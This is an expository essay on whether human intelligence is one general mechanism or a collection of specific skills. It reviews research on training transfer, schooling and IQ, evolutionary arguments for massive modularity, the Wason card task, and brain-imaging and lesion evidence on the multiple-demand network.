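Market arithmetic is a specific skill, and perhaps nobody should expect it to improve the mind in general. But some programmes train working memory, or teach chess or music, in the hope of improving reasoning and schoolwork more broadly.

In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and several colleagues published a meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses of such programmes. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, but its effects on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, were "small or null". The average of these effects fell to zero once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

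Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, list other reviews that found little transfer to distant skills. Meta-analyses by Cooper (2020) and by Sala and Gobet (2020) found no significant effect of music lessons on other cognitive abilities after accounting for study quality. Kassai and colleagues (2019) found that training children's executive skills, such as holding back a wrong response, had large effects on similar tasks but no significant effect on distant ones. Some results are more positive. A review of computer programming lessons by Scherer and colleagues (2019) found benefits for other skills, and *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) reports better inhibitory control and uneven gains in mathematics. However, one small positive result among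 many null results is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a few.

The result for executive skills does not necessarily count against Kovacs and Conway's theory that weak executive processes hold people back on nearly every test. If training strengthened those processes, scores should rise on many different tests, but people can get better at a training task without strengthening any underlying process.

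In a well-known 1980 study, K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon had a student practise repeating strings of digits for more than 200 hours. The student went from 7 digits to 79, mostly by treating groups of digits as running times. Given letters, which can't be treated that way, the student could still repeat only about six. The practice had taught the student an excellent method for remembering digits without improving the rest of their memory.

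The failure of brain training does not refute the view that intelligence depends on one general mechanism, because that mechanism might be no more trainable than height. The failure counts only against the narrower view that such a mechanism exists and that puzzles or chess can strengthen it.

### A year of school, and a reading course that helped with mathematics

Unlike brain training, ordinary schooling seems to raise IQ. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published a meta-analysis of 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. The estimate was about one point when researchers compared people who had scored the same on an earlier test but stayed in school for different lengths of time. It was about two points when a change in the law had kept pupils in school longer, and about five when researchers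 compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The estimate from changes in the law is especially good evidence, because clever pupils choosing to stay in school longer can't explain it.

Still, IQ scores may rise without an improvement in general ability. School teaches vocabulary, arithmetic, sorting things into categories and concentrating on dull questions, all of which IQ tests require. In an earlier study of about a thousand Scots who took tests at 11 and again at about 70, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary found that education seemed to raise particular test scores directly rather than through the general factor. A year of school may teach many separate skills, each of which helps with a few of the questions.

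The trial that Gilbert and Kim analyse shows how learning in one subject can carry over to another. Researchers randomly assigned 30 American schools, with 2,870 participating pupils, to two groups. In one group, pupils followed a reading programme from first to third grade that used science and social studies to build their knowledge. The other group got only the third-grade part. The longer programme improved reading, as intended, and also raised scores on the state mathematics test in fourth grade, 14 months after the programme ended.

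Gilbert and Kim estimate that about half of the gain in mathematics came through better reading in third grade. The link was general reading ability, as measured by standardized tests, rather than knowledge of the lesson topics. This is plausible because nearly all of the mathematics test's published questions are word problems. In one, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, 879 more than on Thursday, and the pupil has to find Thursday's order. A child who is good at arithmetic but takes "more" as an instruction to add will get 2,130 instead of 372.

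So half of this far transfer looks like near transfer, because the children became better readers and then took another test that required reading. Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted this. The other half has no agreed explanation. The split is less certain than the gain, because the researchers assigned the programme at random but could not randomly assign how well each child read afterwards. Something else that improved both reading and mathematics could therefore make reading look more important than it was. However, the estimate held up when Gilbert and Kim tested it against fairly strong hidden influences of this kind.

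### Is all knowledge tied to its situation?

The anthropologist Jean Lave found that American shoppers who compared prices almost perfectly in the supermarket averaged only 59% on an arithmetic test. From results like this and the street vendors, some researchers concluded that knowledge is tied to the setting in which people acquire and use it, a view called situated cognition. In its strongest form, the view is that people don't carry general skills from one setting to another at all.

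John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Learning and Education* (1996). They agreed that some knowledge is hard to use outside the setting where people learned it, but denied that this is true of knowledge in general. They argued that how far a skill carries over depends on the kind of skill, how people learned it and how much they practised. For example, people who had mastered one text editor learned a second much faster, even if its commands looked very different, because the underlying steps of editing were the same. They also observed that the evidence from street vendors shows at most that street skills may not carry over to the classroom, not that school arithmetic is useless on the street.

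The Indian study has since tested that second direction, from school to selling, and the results don't fully support either side. Children could apply school arithmetic to imaginary sales when they had paper and time, but it didn't help them do quick sums in their heads.

Anderson, Reder and Simon also defended abstract teaching. They cited a 1908 experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Half of them had learned how water bends light, which shifts where the target appears to be. At first the lesson made no difference, and both groups needed practice. When the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches, the aim both groups had practiced no longer worked. The boys who knew the principle adapted much faster, because it applied at any depth.

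### Failing to notice and failing to learn

A person who doesn't use a skill on a new task may have the skill but not realise that it applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, and only about 10% of people think of it unaided. Gick and Holyoak first had people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads. About 30% then solved the puzzle, and about 75% did when they were also given a hint that the story might help.

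Racetrack experts seem to have had the same difficulty. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn, in *A day at the stock market*, report that such knowledge does not transfer to unfamiliar situations until somebody points out the similarities. In these cases, people have a more general skill than their behaviour suggests, but they don't recognise when it applies.

The Indian children differed in that hints did not help them. The working children's scores did not improve when Banerjee and colleagues suggested that they think of a bare sum as a market problem. Nor did it help the schoolchildren to get hints to break the Vishal problem into steps and round the numbers. The hints were brief and may have been too weak, but failing to notice the connection between the problems does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The working children had not mastered the written methods, and the schoolchildren had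 no fast method of any kind.

Neither failure shows that a person lacks a general ability to learn. Someone who could learn any trade, but had to learn each one from the beginning, would fail every transfer test. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth tested how well people did a new task after training. They noted that training might not change this but might still help people improve faster with practice. The text editor experiments did measure how fast people learned the second task, which is one reason they found so much transfer.

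The young sellers could clearly learn. Many had worked out on their own that 11 × 43 is 10 × 43 plus another 43, a use of the base-ten system that the schoolchildren showed no sign of having learned in class. Sellers who were still in school also did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, though the two groups did equally well on the Vishal problem.

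## Did evolution build the human mind out of specialised modules?

The young sellers in Kolkata had to learn their arithmetic, but learning requires some mental equipment. Many evolutionary psychologists think this equipment evolved as separate parts, each for one kind of problem that our ancestors regularly faced. The massive modularity hypothesis holds that the mind, including reasoning, consists wholly or mostly of such parts, called modules. It is the strongest version of the collection view. Its supporters and critics have often meant different things by "module".

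### Fodor's modules and a looser kind

Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its best-known meaning in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He considered the essence of a module to be informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on everything the person knows. A standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People who have measured the lines know that they are equal but still see one as longer, because their visual system has no access to this knowledge. Encapsulation is useful because an animal that saw whatever it expected or wanted to see would be unlikely to survive long.

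*Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) lists eight other properties that Fodor thought modules typically have. Such modules handle a narrow class of inputs, work fast and automatically, and produce simple outputs without revealing the steps in between. They also have fixed wiring in the brain, break down in characteristic ways and develop in a characteristic order. A system can have these properties to varying degrees, so it can be more or less modular.

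Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that the central systems, which form beliefs and solve problems, were not. Someone who comes home to an open window may have to consider whether a burglar broke in, her husband forgot to close it, or he was airing out the smell of last night's burnt fish. Any fact may turn out to matter, and she has to judge each explanation by how well it fits everything else she believes. Fodor's view of thinking was therefore closer to the one-mechanism view than to the collection view.

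Evolutionary psychologists usually mean something weaker by "module". H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban argue in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) that a module is a mechanism specialised for a particular function, whether or not it is fast, automatic or encapsulated. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, starts from the everyday sense of a separable working part, like the CD player in a hi-fi system. Modules of this kind may be clumsily built and may share components.

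Modules may also learn. A desert ant uses the position of the sun to keep track of the distance and direction to its nest as it walks. Carruthers points out that this system is specialised for learning something new on every trip. Massive modularity therefore doesn't imply that behaviour is fixed at birth.

### Four arguments for massive modularity

Cosmides and Tooby (1994) make the main arguments in *Origins of domain specificity*. Their engineering argument is that different problems often need different solutions, and a mechanism that solves only one problem can be fast and reliable because it doesn't have to compromise between competing demands. Natural selection favours better designs, and our ancestors had to find food, choose mates, avoid predators and much else, so we should expect many specialised mechanisms. Vervet monkeys, for example, climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up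 or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up to search the grass for a snake. They have a separate alarm call for each predator, because listeners wouldn't know from a single call what to do.

Fodor replied, in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), that even a mind shaped by natural selection need not be massively modular. He also doubted that selection had shaped human thought. He reasoned that humans and apes have very similar brains but very different minds, so a small change in the brain might have transformed the mind without a long period of selection for each ability. *Fodor on Cognition, Modularity, and Adaptationism* critically examines both his claim about modularity and his doubt about selection.

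That is possible, but the engineering argument has a problem even if natural selection alone shaped the mind. As with Armstrong's imaginary minds, whether specialised designs do better depends on the resources each design needs, and nobody knows which designs were available to our ancestors. A single mechanism could store all three responses the monkeys need.

In their error argument, Cosmides and Tooby argue that a creature that learns by trial and error needs a standard of error, and that no single standard works in every domain. Avoiding sex with a brother improves a woman's chances of leaving healthy descendants, but refusing to help him may reduce the number of relatives who carry her genes. A general learner that discovered the first fact would not know whether to avoid helping him too. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that a mind needs as many specialised mechanisms as there are incompatible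 standards of success.

Fodor answered that the function of cognition is to form true beliefs, and that truth is the same standard in every domain. This answer works for beliefs but does not explain where goals come from. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that inborn motives supply them. Hunger narrows the countless things a child could do to those that might bring food, and a full stomach shows that one has worked. The child can cry, copy someone else or make a plan. Evolution had to supply the hunger but not a separate method of satisfying it. The error argument is therefore good evidence for specialised motives but much weaker evidence for specialised reasoning.

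The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is that people act on information that they could not have gathered in one lifetime. Cosmides and Tooby's example is a rule discovered by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$C<rB.$$

Here $C$ is the cost to the helper and $B$ the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and $r$ is how closely the two are related (½ for full siblings). Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman 10 and gain him 12. The formula halves his benefit to 6, which is less than her cost, so selection favours refusing. For her brother, it is her cost that is halved, to 5, so selection favours a brother who asks for help. Their mother is equally related to both and compares 10 with 12, so selection favours a mother who encourages it. The woman can't observe the long-term effects on her genes, and her family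 has an interest in teaching her the wrong rule. Selection can build in the right one because it works through the results of many lives.

Fodor accepted that some knowledge must be inborn, and thought that children could not learn a language without it. But he denied that inborn knowledge has to be inside a module.

The argument from combinatorial explosion is that a general problem solver would have too many possibilities to consider. If a forager can do ten things at each step and wants to plan twelve steps ahead, there are $10^{12}$ possible plans. Checking them all at a million a second would take more than eleven days. A forager who knew enough to reject all but two options at each step would have only 4,096 plans to check, which would take about four thousandths of a second.

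Fodor agreed that any system that tries to consider everything it knows faces this problem. He concluded that nobody understands how central thought handles the problem, but he still denied that modules are the explanation.

### One reader with a library

The knowledge that saves the forager could belong to a module or to a general reasoner. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) offers the library model as an alternative to modules. In this model, the mind has many inborn bodies of specialised knowledge, but the same general mechanisms reason with all of them, much as one reader can consult a book about plants and another about people.

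Samuels argues that Cosmides and Tooby conflate two kinds of general mechanism. Both can work in any domain, but one has no inborn knowledge of those domains and the other has plenty. The arguments are effective against the first kind, but the second could know Hamilton's rule, the different standards of error and which plans to ignore. It would still have to find the relevant knowledge in time, so inborn knowledge doesn't remove the combinatorial problem altogether.

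The two theories are hard to tell apart by experiment. In a standard test of understanding other minds, a child watches Sally put a marble in one place and leave. Anne moves the marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds usually pass. Samuels reports that autistic teenagers and adults often struggled with such tests even when their IQs were normal, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, usually passed despite average IQs in the 50s or 60s.

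These results suggest a module for understanding minds that is damaged in one group and intact in the other, although people with Williams syndrome failed harder tests of the same ability. Their module may be partly damaged, or it may be intact and their general reasoning weak. On the library model, they may instead have all the usual knowledge about minds but a general reasoner that can use it only in simple cases. Samuels finds no reason in these results to prefer any of the three explanations.

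### Can modules do our thinking?

Fodor's main objection to massive modularity was that modules could not infer the best explanation of the facts. Clarke explains in *The Mind Almost Works That Way* that such inferences depend on properties of whole sets of beliefs, such as simplicity and relevance. A module has access to only some of the beliefs, so it can't judge the whole set.

Carruthers draws a different conclusion from this argument. He and Fodor agree that a computer that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would never finish. Fodor was sure that people's thinking draws on everything they know, so he gave up hope of explaining it computationally. Carruthers is more confident that the mind is computational, so he concludes that it must consist mostly of modules, each with access to limited information. He adds that Fodor relied too much on the example of science. Scientists can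 search widely for the best explanation because many of them work on it for years, and one person's everyday thinking may be much less thorough.

In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different objection. He argues that Fodor's criticism is about a mind built like a Turing machine, while Pinker himself claims only that the mind computes in some way.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber goes further than most defenders of modules and allows some as small as a single concept. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, he suggests how they might produce context-sensitive thinking. In his example, he normally concludes from a wet street that it has rained, but not if he remembers that today is the first of the month, when the street is washed. On his account, many modules compete for limited processing resources. The date and the wet street together make the fact about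 washing stand out, so it gets the resources without a central reasoner having to decide that the date is relevant.

Sperber admits this is only a vague line of research. The competition works only if the facts that stand out are usually the useful ones, and the street example doesn't explain why they would be. But the example does show that sensitivity to context doesn't by itself prove there is a general reasoner.

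People can also combine ideas from any domains, such as horses and beliefs, in one thought. Carruthers suggests that language, itself a module, joins the outputs of the others. His evidence includes navigation experiments. Researchers showed rats food in a corner of a rectangular box, then disoriented them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same shape. They ignored patterns and smells that distinguished the two, although they could use these cues in other tasks.

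Children under about six did the same in a room with one coloured wall. Adults normally used the colour, but stopped when they had to repeat speech aloud as they heard it. Repeating a complex rhythm didn't have this effect, which suggests that people need language to combine colour with shape. But Amy Learmonth and colleagues later found that young children did use the coloured wall in a larger room. If a separate module for geometry exists, it is less isolated than the first results implied.

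### What might the parts be specialised for?

Even if the mind consists of specialised parts, they need not correspond to problems such as finding a mate or avoiding snakes. Cosmides and Tooby compare mental mechanisms to organs such as the heart and liver. Yudkowsky thinks Cosmides and Tooby are closer to the truth than people who see the mind as a blank slate, but objects that the heart is specialised for pumping blood, not for running down prey, and helps with hunting because it helps with everything the body does. Similarly, the important parts of the mind might be specialised for memory or for forming categories, and work together on problems of every kind.

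Yudkowsky argues that, compared with chimpanzees, humans can learn far more tasks that their ancestors never faced, which more modules for ancestral tasks would not explain. Egeland likewise cites researchers who see no reason why the boundaries between evolutionary problems should match those between mental mechanisms.

Cosmides and Tooby reply to arguments of this kind that natural selection can't favour an ability because it will be useful later. People's success at chess or statistics can't explain how their minds evolved, because those tasks did not exist then. But Chiappe and MacDonald argue that our ancestors regularly faced new problems. European pollen records show that over the past million years, wet forest repeatedly gave way to cold, dry grassland, and some swings between icy and warm conditions took only decades. Each change brought different problems, so selection could favour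 a general ability to solve new ones.

Ravens may have such an ability too. When the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, some ravens pulled the string up with their beaks, held each loop with a foot, and pulled again. Each movement may have been inborn, but the sequence was new. Heinrich thought the birds had worked it out in advance, because they did it without a long period of trial and error. Later experiments with New Caledonian crows suggest a simpler possibility, that birds repeat a pull because they see it bring the food closer.

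Chiappe and MacDonald accept specialised mechanisms for stable problems, such as seeing in three dimensions. They also agree with Cosmides and Tooby that people could not have evolved with general mechanisms alone. Cosmides and Tooby allow some general mechanisms among the specialised ones, and have since proposed an ability to improvise. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the mind relies on general mechanisms.

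Tooby later took a stronger position in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), arguing that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concluded that intelligence grows by combining different "idiot savants", and that nobody will find a master algorithm or get general intelligence just by adding transistors.

This claim is too strong to be a law, since Laplace's rule for predicting coin flips shows that a general method can require little computation. Language models have also become better at nearly everything as they have grown, which counts against Tooby's doubts about size. But they might still contain many specialised programs learned in training, so their broad ability doesn't refute his account of how intelligence works internally.

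### The four-card puzzle

As well as making arguments, Cosmides and Tooby tested how people reason. In *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (2015), they explain that they chose reasoning because psychologists often regard it as the clearest case of a general ability, so a specialised mechanism there would suggest that such mechanisms are common. They focused on social exchange, in which one person provides a benefit on condition that the other gives something in return. Exchange can evolve only if people can detect cheats who take the benefit without meeting the condition.

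Their main tool was a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule allows an even number to have any letter on the back. Only about one person in ten gets the puzzle right.

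People do much better with some other rules of the same form. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine they were police officers enforcing a drinking age of 19. The four cards represented people in a bar, with each person's drink on one side and age on the other. In 1989, Cosmides invented a culture in which cassava root was a scarce treat for married men, who had facial tattoos.

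| Rule | Cards showing | Right choice | People who got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a vowel, there is an even number | E, K, 4, 7 | E and 7 | About 10% |
| If a person is drinking beer, they must be over 19 | Beer, Coke, 22, 16 | Beer and 16 | About 75% |
| If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo | Cassava, nuts, tattoo, no tattoo | Cassava and no tattoo | About 75% |

Familiarity can't explain the result for cassava, since nobody had met the rule before. When Cosmides presented the same rule as a mere description of who ate what, only about a quarter of people got it right. She also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, then he eats cassava root". The logically correct choice was now to check the man with a tattoo and the man eating nuts. About two thirds of people instead chose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, which is logically wrong but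 would catch anyone eating cassava without a tattoo. This is the most striking result in the series, though people may have understood the reversed rule to mean that only men with tattoos were allowed to eat cassava.

Cosmides and Tooby also report that children understand cheating by the age of three or four, and that people who live by hunting and gardening in the Amazon detect it as well as people in market economies. These findings fit an inborn specialisation. But social exchange exists in every known culture, so children everywhere have plenty of chances to learn about it.

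### The patient R.M.

A possible objection is that people reason well about all rules on what one must or may do, not just those about social exchange. They are good, for instance, at checking safety rules such as "If you work with toxic gas, you must wear a mask". In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) compared the two kinds of rule in R.M., a man with damage to both sides of the limbic system, brain regions important for emotion and social life. R.M. solved 70% of the safety problems but only 39% of the social exchange problems. Healthy people did about equally well on both.

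The result is evidence that reasoning about exchange depends on something that reasoning about safety does not. However, R.M. is only one patient, and a patient with the opposite pattern would strengthen the case. R.M. may also have lost something other than a reasoning module. On Samuels's library model, it could be knowledge about exchange that a general reasoner needs. Difficulty in judging people's intentions might also impair reasoning about exchange but not safety, because cheating involves intentions and failing to wear a mask need not.

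### Success without a cheat detector

Fodor had a simpler explanation of the original contrast. In the vowel puzzle, people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the drinking puzzle they take the rule for granted and look for someone who is breaking it. The rule itself then directs their attention to beer drinkers and people who are too young, without a module. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby answered in 2010 with experiments in which people did worse at finding rule-breakers who had acted by accident or gained nothing by breaking the rule. One would expect this if people were looking for cheats, but Fodor's explanation doesn't predict it.

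Sperber defends massive modularity but rejects the card puzzle as evidence for it. In 1995, he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people hardly reason about the rule's logic. Instead, they notice whatever consequence of the rule seems most relevant and choose the cards that test it. A vowel with an even number comes to mind easily because the rule mentions both, and an underage drinker comes to mind just as easily because people already have a name for one and know why it matters.

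If this is right, the puzzle should become easier whenever a story makes the forbidden combination easy to think of and worth looking for. Sperber and his co-authors told people about a machine that printed numbers on the fronts of cards and letters on the backs. It was supposed to print an E behind every 6, but a fault had made it print an A behind some 6s. The manager repaired it and announced that if a card now had a 6 on the front, it had an E on the back. More than half correctly chose the 6 and the A, although the story has no cheats and the cards are as abstract as Wason's.

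This shows that people don't need a cheat detector to do well on the puzzle, but they may still have one, since several mechanisms could make the right cards stand out. R.M.'s results are harder to explain by relevance alone, unless his injury stopped violations of social rules from seeming important.

Language models offer another comparison, because evolution never gave them a cheat detector. In a 2024 study, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave several models versions of the card puzzle. Like people, the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary or nonsensical ones. A learner can therefore acquire a human-like sensitivity to content without an inborn mechanism for each kind of rule. But the models learned from human writing. If people do have a cheat detector, their writing may reflect it, and a model could pick up the pattern from it.

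Those models are now old, and a newer model that writes out its reasoning can check each card in turn, whatever the rule is about. Its success on the standard version is not very informative, because the puzzle and its solution appear in many textbooks.

### Is the dispute a misunderstanding?

*Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) argues that the two sides have been talking past each other for decades. It distinguishes three levels for describing a mind. The intentional level describes a person who sees, wants and decides. The functional level describes only mechanisms, which turn inputs into outputs. The implementational level describes brain cells and chemicals.

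Pietraszewski and Wertz read Fodor as working at the intentional level. His modules are the parts of the mind that the person can't control or look into, and his central systems are where the person does the thinking. They place evolutionary psychologists at the functional level, where the person is also made of mechanisms. Nothing at that level has access to all the information in the mind, so it makes no sense to ask which mechanisms lack it. Massive modularity is then the claim that the mind consists of evolved functions, their by-products and noise, which Pietraszewski and Wertz consider "boringly axiomatic" for anyone who accepts natural selection.

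Pietraszewski and Wertz are right that critics have often attacked evolutionary psychologists for claims about encapsulation that they never made. But their definition makes massive modularity true by removing most of what people disagree about. Even a single mechanism that evolved to do all our reasoning would count as a module, because it would have a function. They also say that it isn't very meaningful to ask how many mechanisms there are. The digestive system is one mechanism, but so are the small intestine and each of the tiny projections that line it.

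Egeland replies that most people on both sides use "module" to mean a domain-specific mechanism. Whether all mental mechanisms are modules in this sense is a factual question, and the theory of natural selection doesn't imply an answer. He also finds Pietraszewski and Wertz inconsistent, because they call modularity axiomatic but then make the much stronger claim that general-purpose mechanisms are inadequate.

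Egeland recommends that researchers say which of Fodor's properties they mean and then derive predictions that could turn out false. One of his examples is a prediction about whether scores on different mental tests correlate. Independent modules for separate domains give no reason to expect the positive correlations that Spearman found. But Thomson used dice to produce such correlations by having tests share elements, and Carruthers allows modules to share parts. So a defender of massive modularity can accept the correlations if the modules are not independent.

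## Does the brain contain general-purpose machinery?

Brain scans and injuries give more direct evidence about mental machinery than test scores or puzzles do. If intelligence is a collection of specific skills, some brain regions should respond to one domain and little else, whereas a single general mechanism should show up as a region or network that takes part in nearly every hard task. Neuroscientists have found both, often next to each other.

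### A region for faces

In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned people with functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in nearby neurons. They found a patch on the underside of the brain that responded much more to faces than to houses or hands.

Injuries can prove that the brain needs a region for a task, which activity in the region cannot. Some people with damage near this patch can't recognise their own family by sight but can still recognise most objects. In the same year, Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann described C.K., who could hardly recognise objects after a head injury but was normal with faces. Looking at a painting of a face made of vegetables, C.K. saw the face and missed the vegetables. If a single mechanism recognised both faces and objects, damage would always affect the harder of the two more,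 and these patients could not have opposite problems.

This evidence is consistent with Fodor's view that perception and language are modular but thinking is not. The harder question is whether thinking has machinery that works in every domain.

### Regions that work harder on almost everything

In 2000, John Duncan and Adrian Owen compared brain scans taken during tasks as different as choosing a response, remembering a list and solving a problem. They found that much the same parts of the frontal lobes were active in all of them. Duncan later called these regions, along with some further back in the parietal lobes, the multiple-demand network because they become more active when almost any task gets harder.

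Most of the early evidence came from averages over many people, which can show overlap that no single brain has. Suppose half of all people use one patch of cortex for arithmetic and the patch next to it for remembering lists, and the other half use the two patches the other way round. The average would show both patches active in both tasks, although nobody has a patch that does both.

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013) avoided this problem in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* by analysing each brain separately. They used seven tasks, each with an easy and a hard version.

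| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Read a string of items, then say whether a given item was in it | Sentences | Made-up words |
| Add three numbers to a starting number | Numbers from 2 to 4 | Numbers from 6 to 8 |
| Remember squares in a grid of twelve | Four squares | Eight squares |
| Remember digits written as words | Four digits | Eight digits |
| Press the button for the digit that differs from the other two | 100, where the 1 is in first place | 212, where the 1 is in second place |
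| The same with words | The word's place matches the button | The word's place conflicts with the button |
| Name the colour of the letters | Words such as "huge" | Colour words, often in a different colour |

Forty people did the reading task, and between 13 and 16 of them did each of the others. Fedorenko and colleagues used the reading task to find, in each person, the parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that responded more strongly to made-up words. They then measured how those same parts responded to the other tasks. Most of the 18 regions they examined responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks.

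The rest of the brain behaved differently. Regions that respond strongly to sentences, some directly next to the network, responded weakly or not at all to such tasks. Other regions became less active as people concentrated. Assem, Glasser and colleagues later used scans of 449 people to narrow the network to a core of ten patches in each half of the brain (*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, 2020).

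A general-purpose region might still be made up of specialized groups of neurons, because even the smallest spot that a scanner can distinguish contains a huge number of neurons. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* points out that a region could respond to everything because each of its neurons does, or because separate groups of neurons do separate jobs. Recordings from monkeys suggest that at least some of the generality extends to single neurons. In 2010, Jason Cromer, Jefferson Roy and Earl Miller trained monkeys to tell cats from dogs and sports cars from saloon cars, and many neurons in the frontal lobes took part in both distinctions.

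### Damage to the network

In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010) tested whether fluid intelligence depends on the network by studying 80 patients with injuries confined to one area of the cortex. Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, so the researchers predicted each patient's earlier score from age and performance on a reading test, which brain damage usually leaves intact. They then subtracted the predicted score from the current one to estimate the loss. The more of the network an injury had destroyed, the more fluid intelligence the patient had lost. Damage outside the network did not predict any loss.

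The relationship was not very strong. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues analyzed the same patients again in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018). They found a correlation of −0.30 between damage to the network and change in fluid intelligence, so the damage accounted for about 9% of the variation between patients. For damage to the language regions, the correlation was 0.04.

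Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, which tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on 12 puzzles from Raven's Matrices. Healthy people averaged 8.7, patients with damage to the right frontal lobe 6.5, and patients with damage to the left frontal lobe 7.7. Patients with damage elsewhere averaged 8.1, which was not reliably below normal. Scores did not differ significantly by whether patients had damage in the multiple-demand network or by what share of their damage was there.

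These null results are weaker than the sample size suggests. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some damage in the network, which left only 23 without any for comparison. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured damage as the percentage of each injury that fell inside the network. A 2 cm³ injury entirely inside it would count as 100%, and a 60 cm³ injury half inside it as 50%, although the larger injury would destroy fifteen times as much of the network.

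Cipolotti and colleagues' criticism of the earlier work is better founded. They point out that among Woolgar's 44 frontal patients, the link between network damage and fluid intelligence was no longer significant after allowing for damage elsewhere. The evidence for the parietal part of the network came from only nine or ten patients, in whom the correlation was −0.65. Cipolotti and colleagues found a correlation of −0.06 in a larger group, but that group had at most 20 patients, and the difference between such small groups could easily be due to chance. Both teams have evidence that fluid intelligence depends on parts of the frontal lobes, but they disagree about whether it depends on the whole network.

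Studies of other patients have not settled the question. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) reports that, among 241 patients, the damage that lowered *g* was in a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and the fibres that connect them. But in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025), patients with damage towards the back of the brain reasoned about as well as healthy people. This second study overlaps with that of Cipolotti and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent check.

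Mole and colleagues also found differences between the left and right frontal lobes. Analogies, deductions and Raven's puzzles depended mainly on the right. Naming the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour, one of the seven tasks Fedorenko and colleagues used, depended mainly on the left. Regions that become active together can evidently make different contributions, and some of the network's generality may come from specialised regions that are usually active together.

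Fluid intelligence also doesn't cover everything that people need to run their lives. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2021) asked 32 patients to imagine a job interview at a hotel. The patients had nine minutes to divide equally among three sorting jobs, none of which they could finish. A clock faced away from them until they chose to check it. Many patients divided their time badly, but neither their loss of fluid intelligence nor the amount of damage to the network explained how badly. The researchers suggest that lifelike tasks have so many interacting parts that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them.

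### Reasoning without language

Language is another candidate for general-purpose machinery, since people can use it to state a problem in any domain. Carruthers suggested that language joins the outputs of separate modules. If adults reason in language, severe damage to the language regions should destroy reasoning.

Woolgar and colleagues found the reverse of their main result when they tested how many words beginning with a given letter patients could think of. Damage to the language regions predicted poor scores (a correlation of −0.28), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not. The method partly produced this contrast, because the researchers had first removed the part of each score that fluid intelligence could predict. They also excluded people with obvious aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, so the study could not show what happens when language is largely lost.

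Kean, Fung and colleagues tested two such people in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (2026). Both had extensive damage to the left half of the brain and could no longer understand complex sentences. Dolan reports in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (2026) that, on a set of problems in which they had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, one solved 76% and the other 98%, about as well as healthy people. On puzzles made of shapes, they scored well above average for their age.

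Two patients who could reason despite severe language impairment are enough to refute the claim that every adult needs intact language to reason. Their cases also make it unlikely that language and reasoning depend on a single mechanism, because severe damage to it should have impaired both. However, both patients had used language for years before their injuries, so their cases do not show that a child could learn to reason without it.

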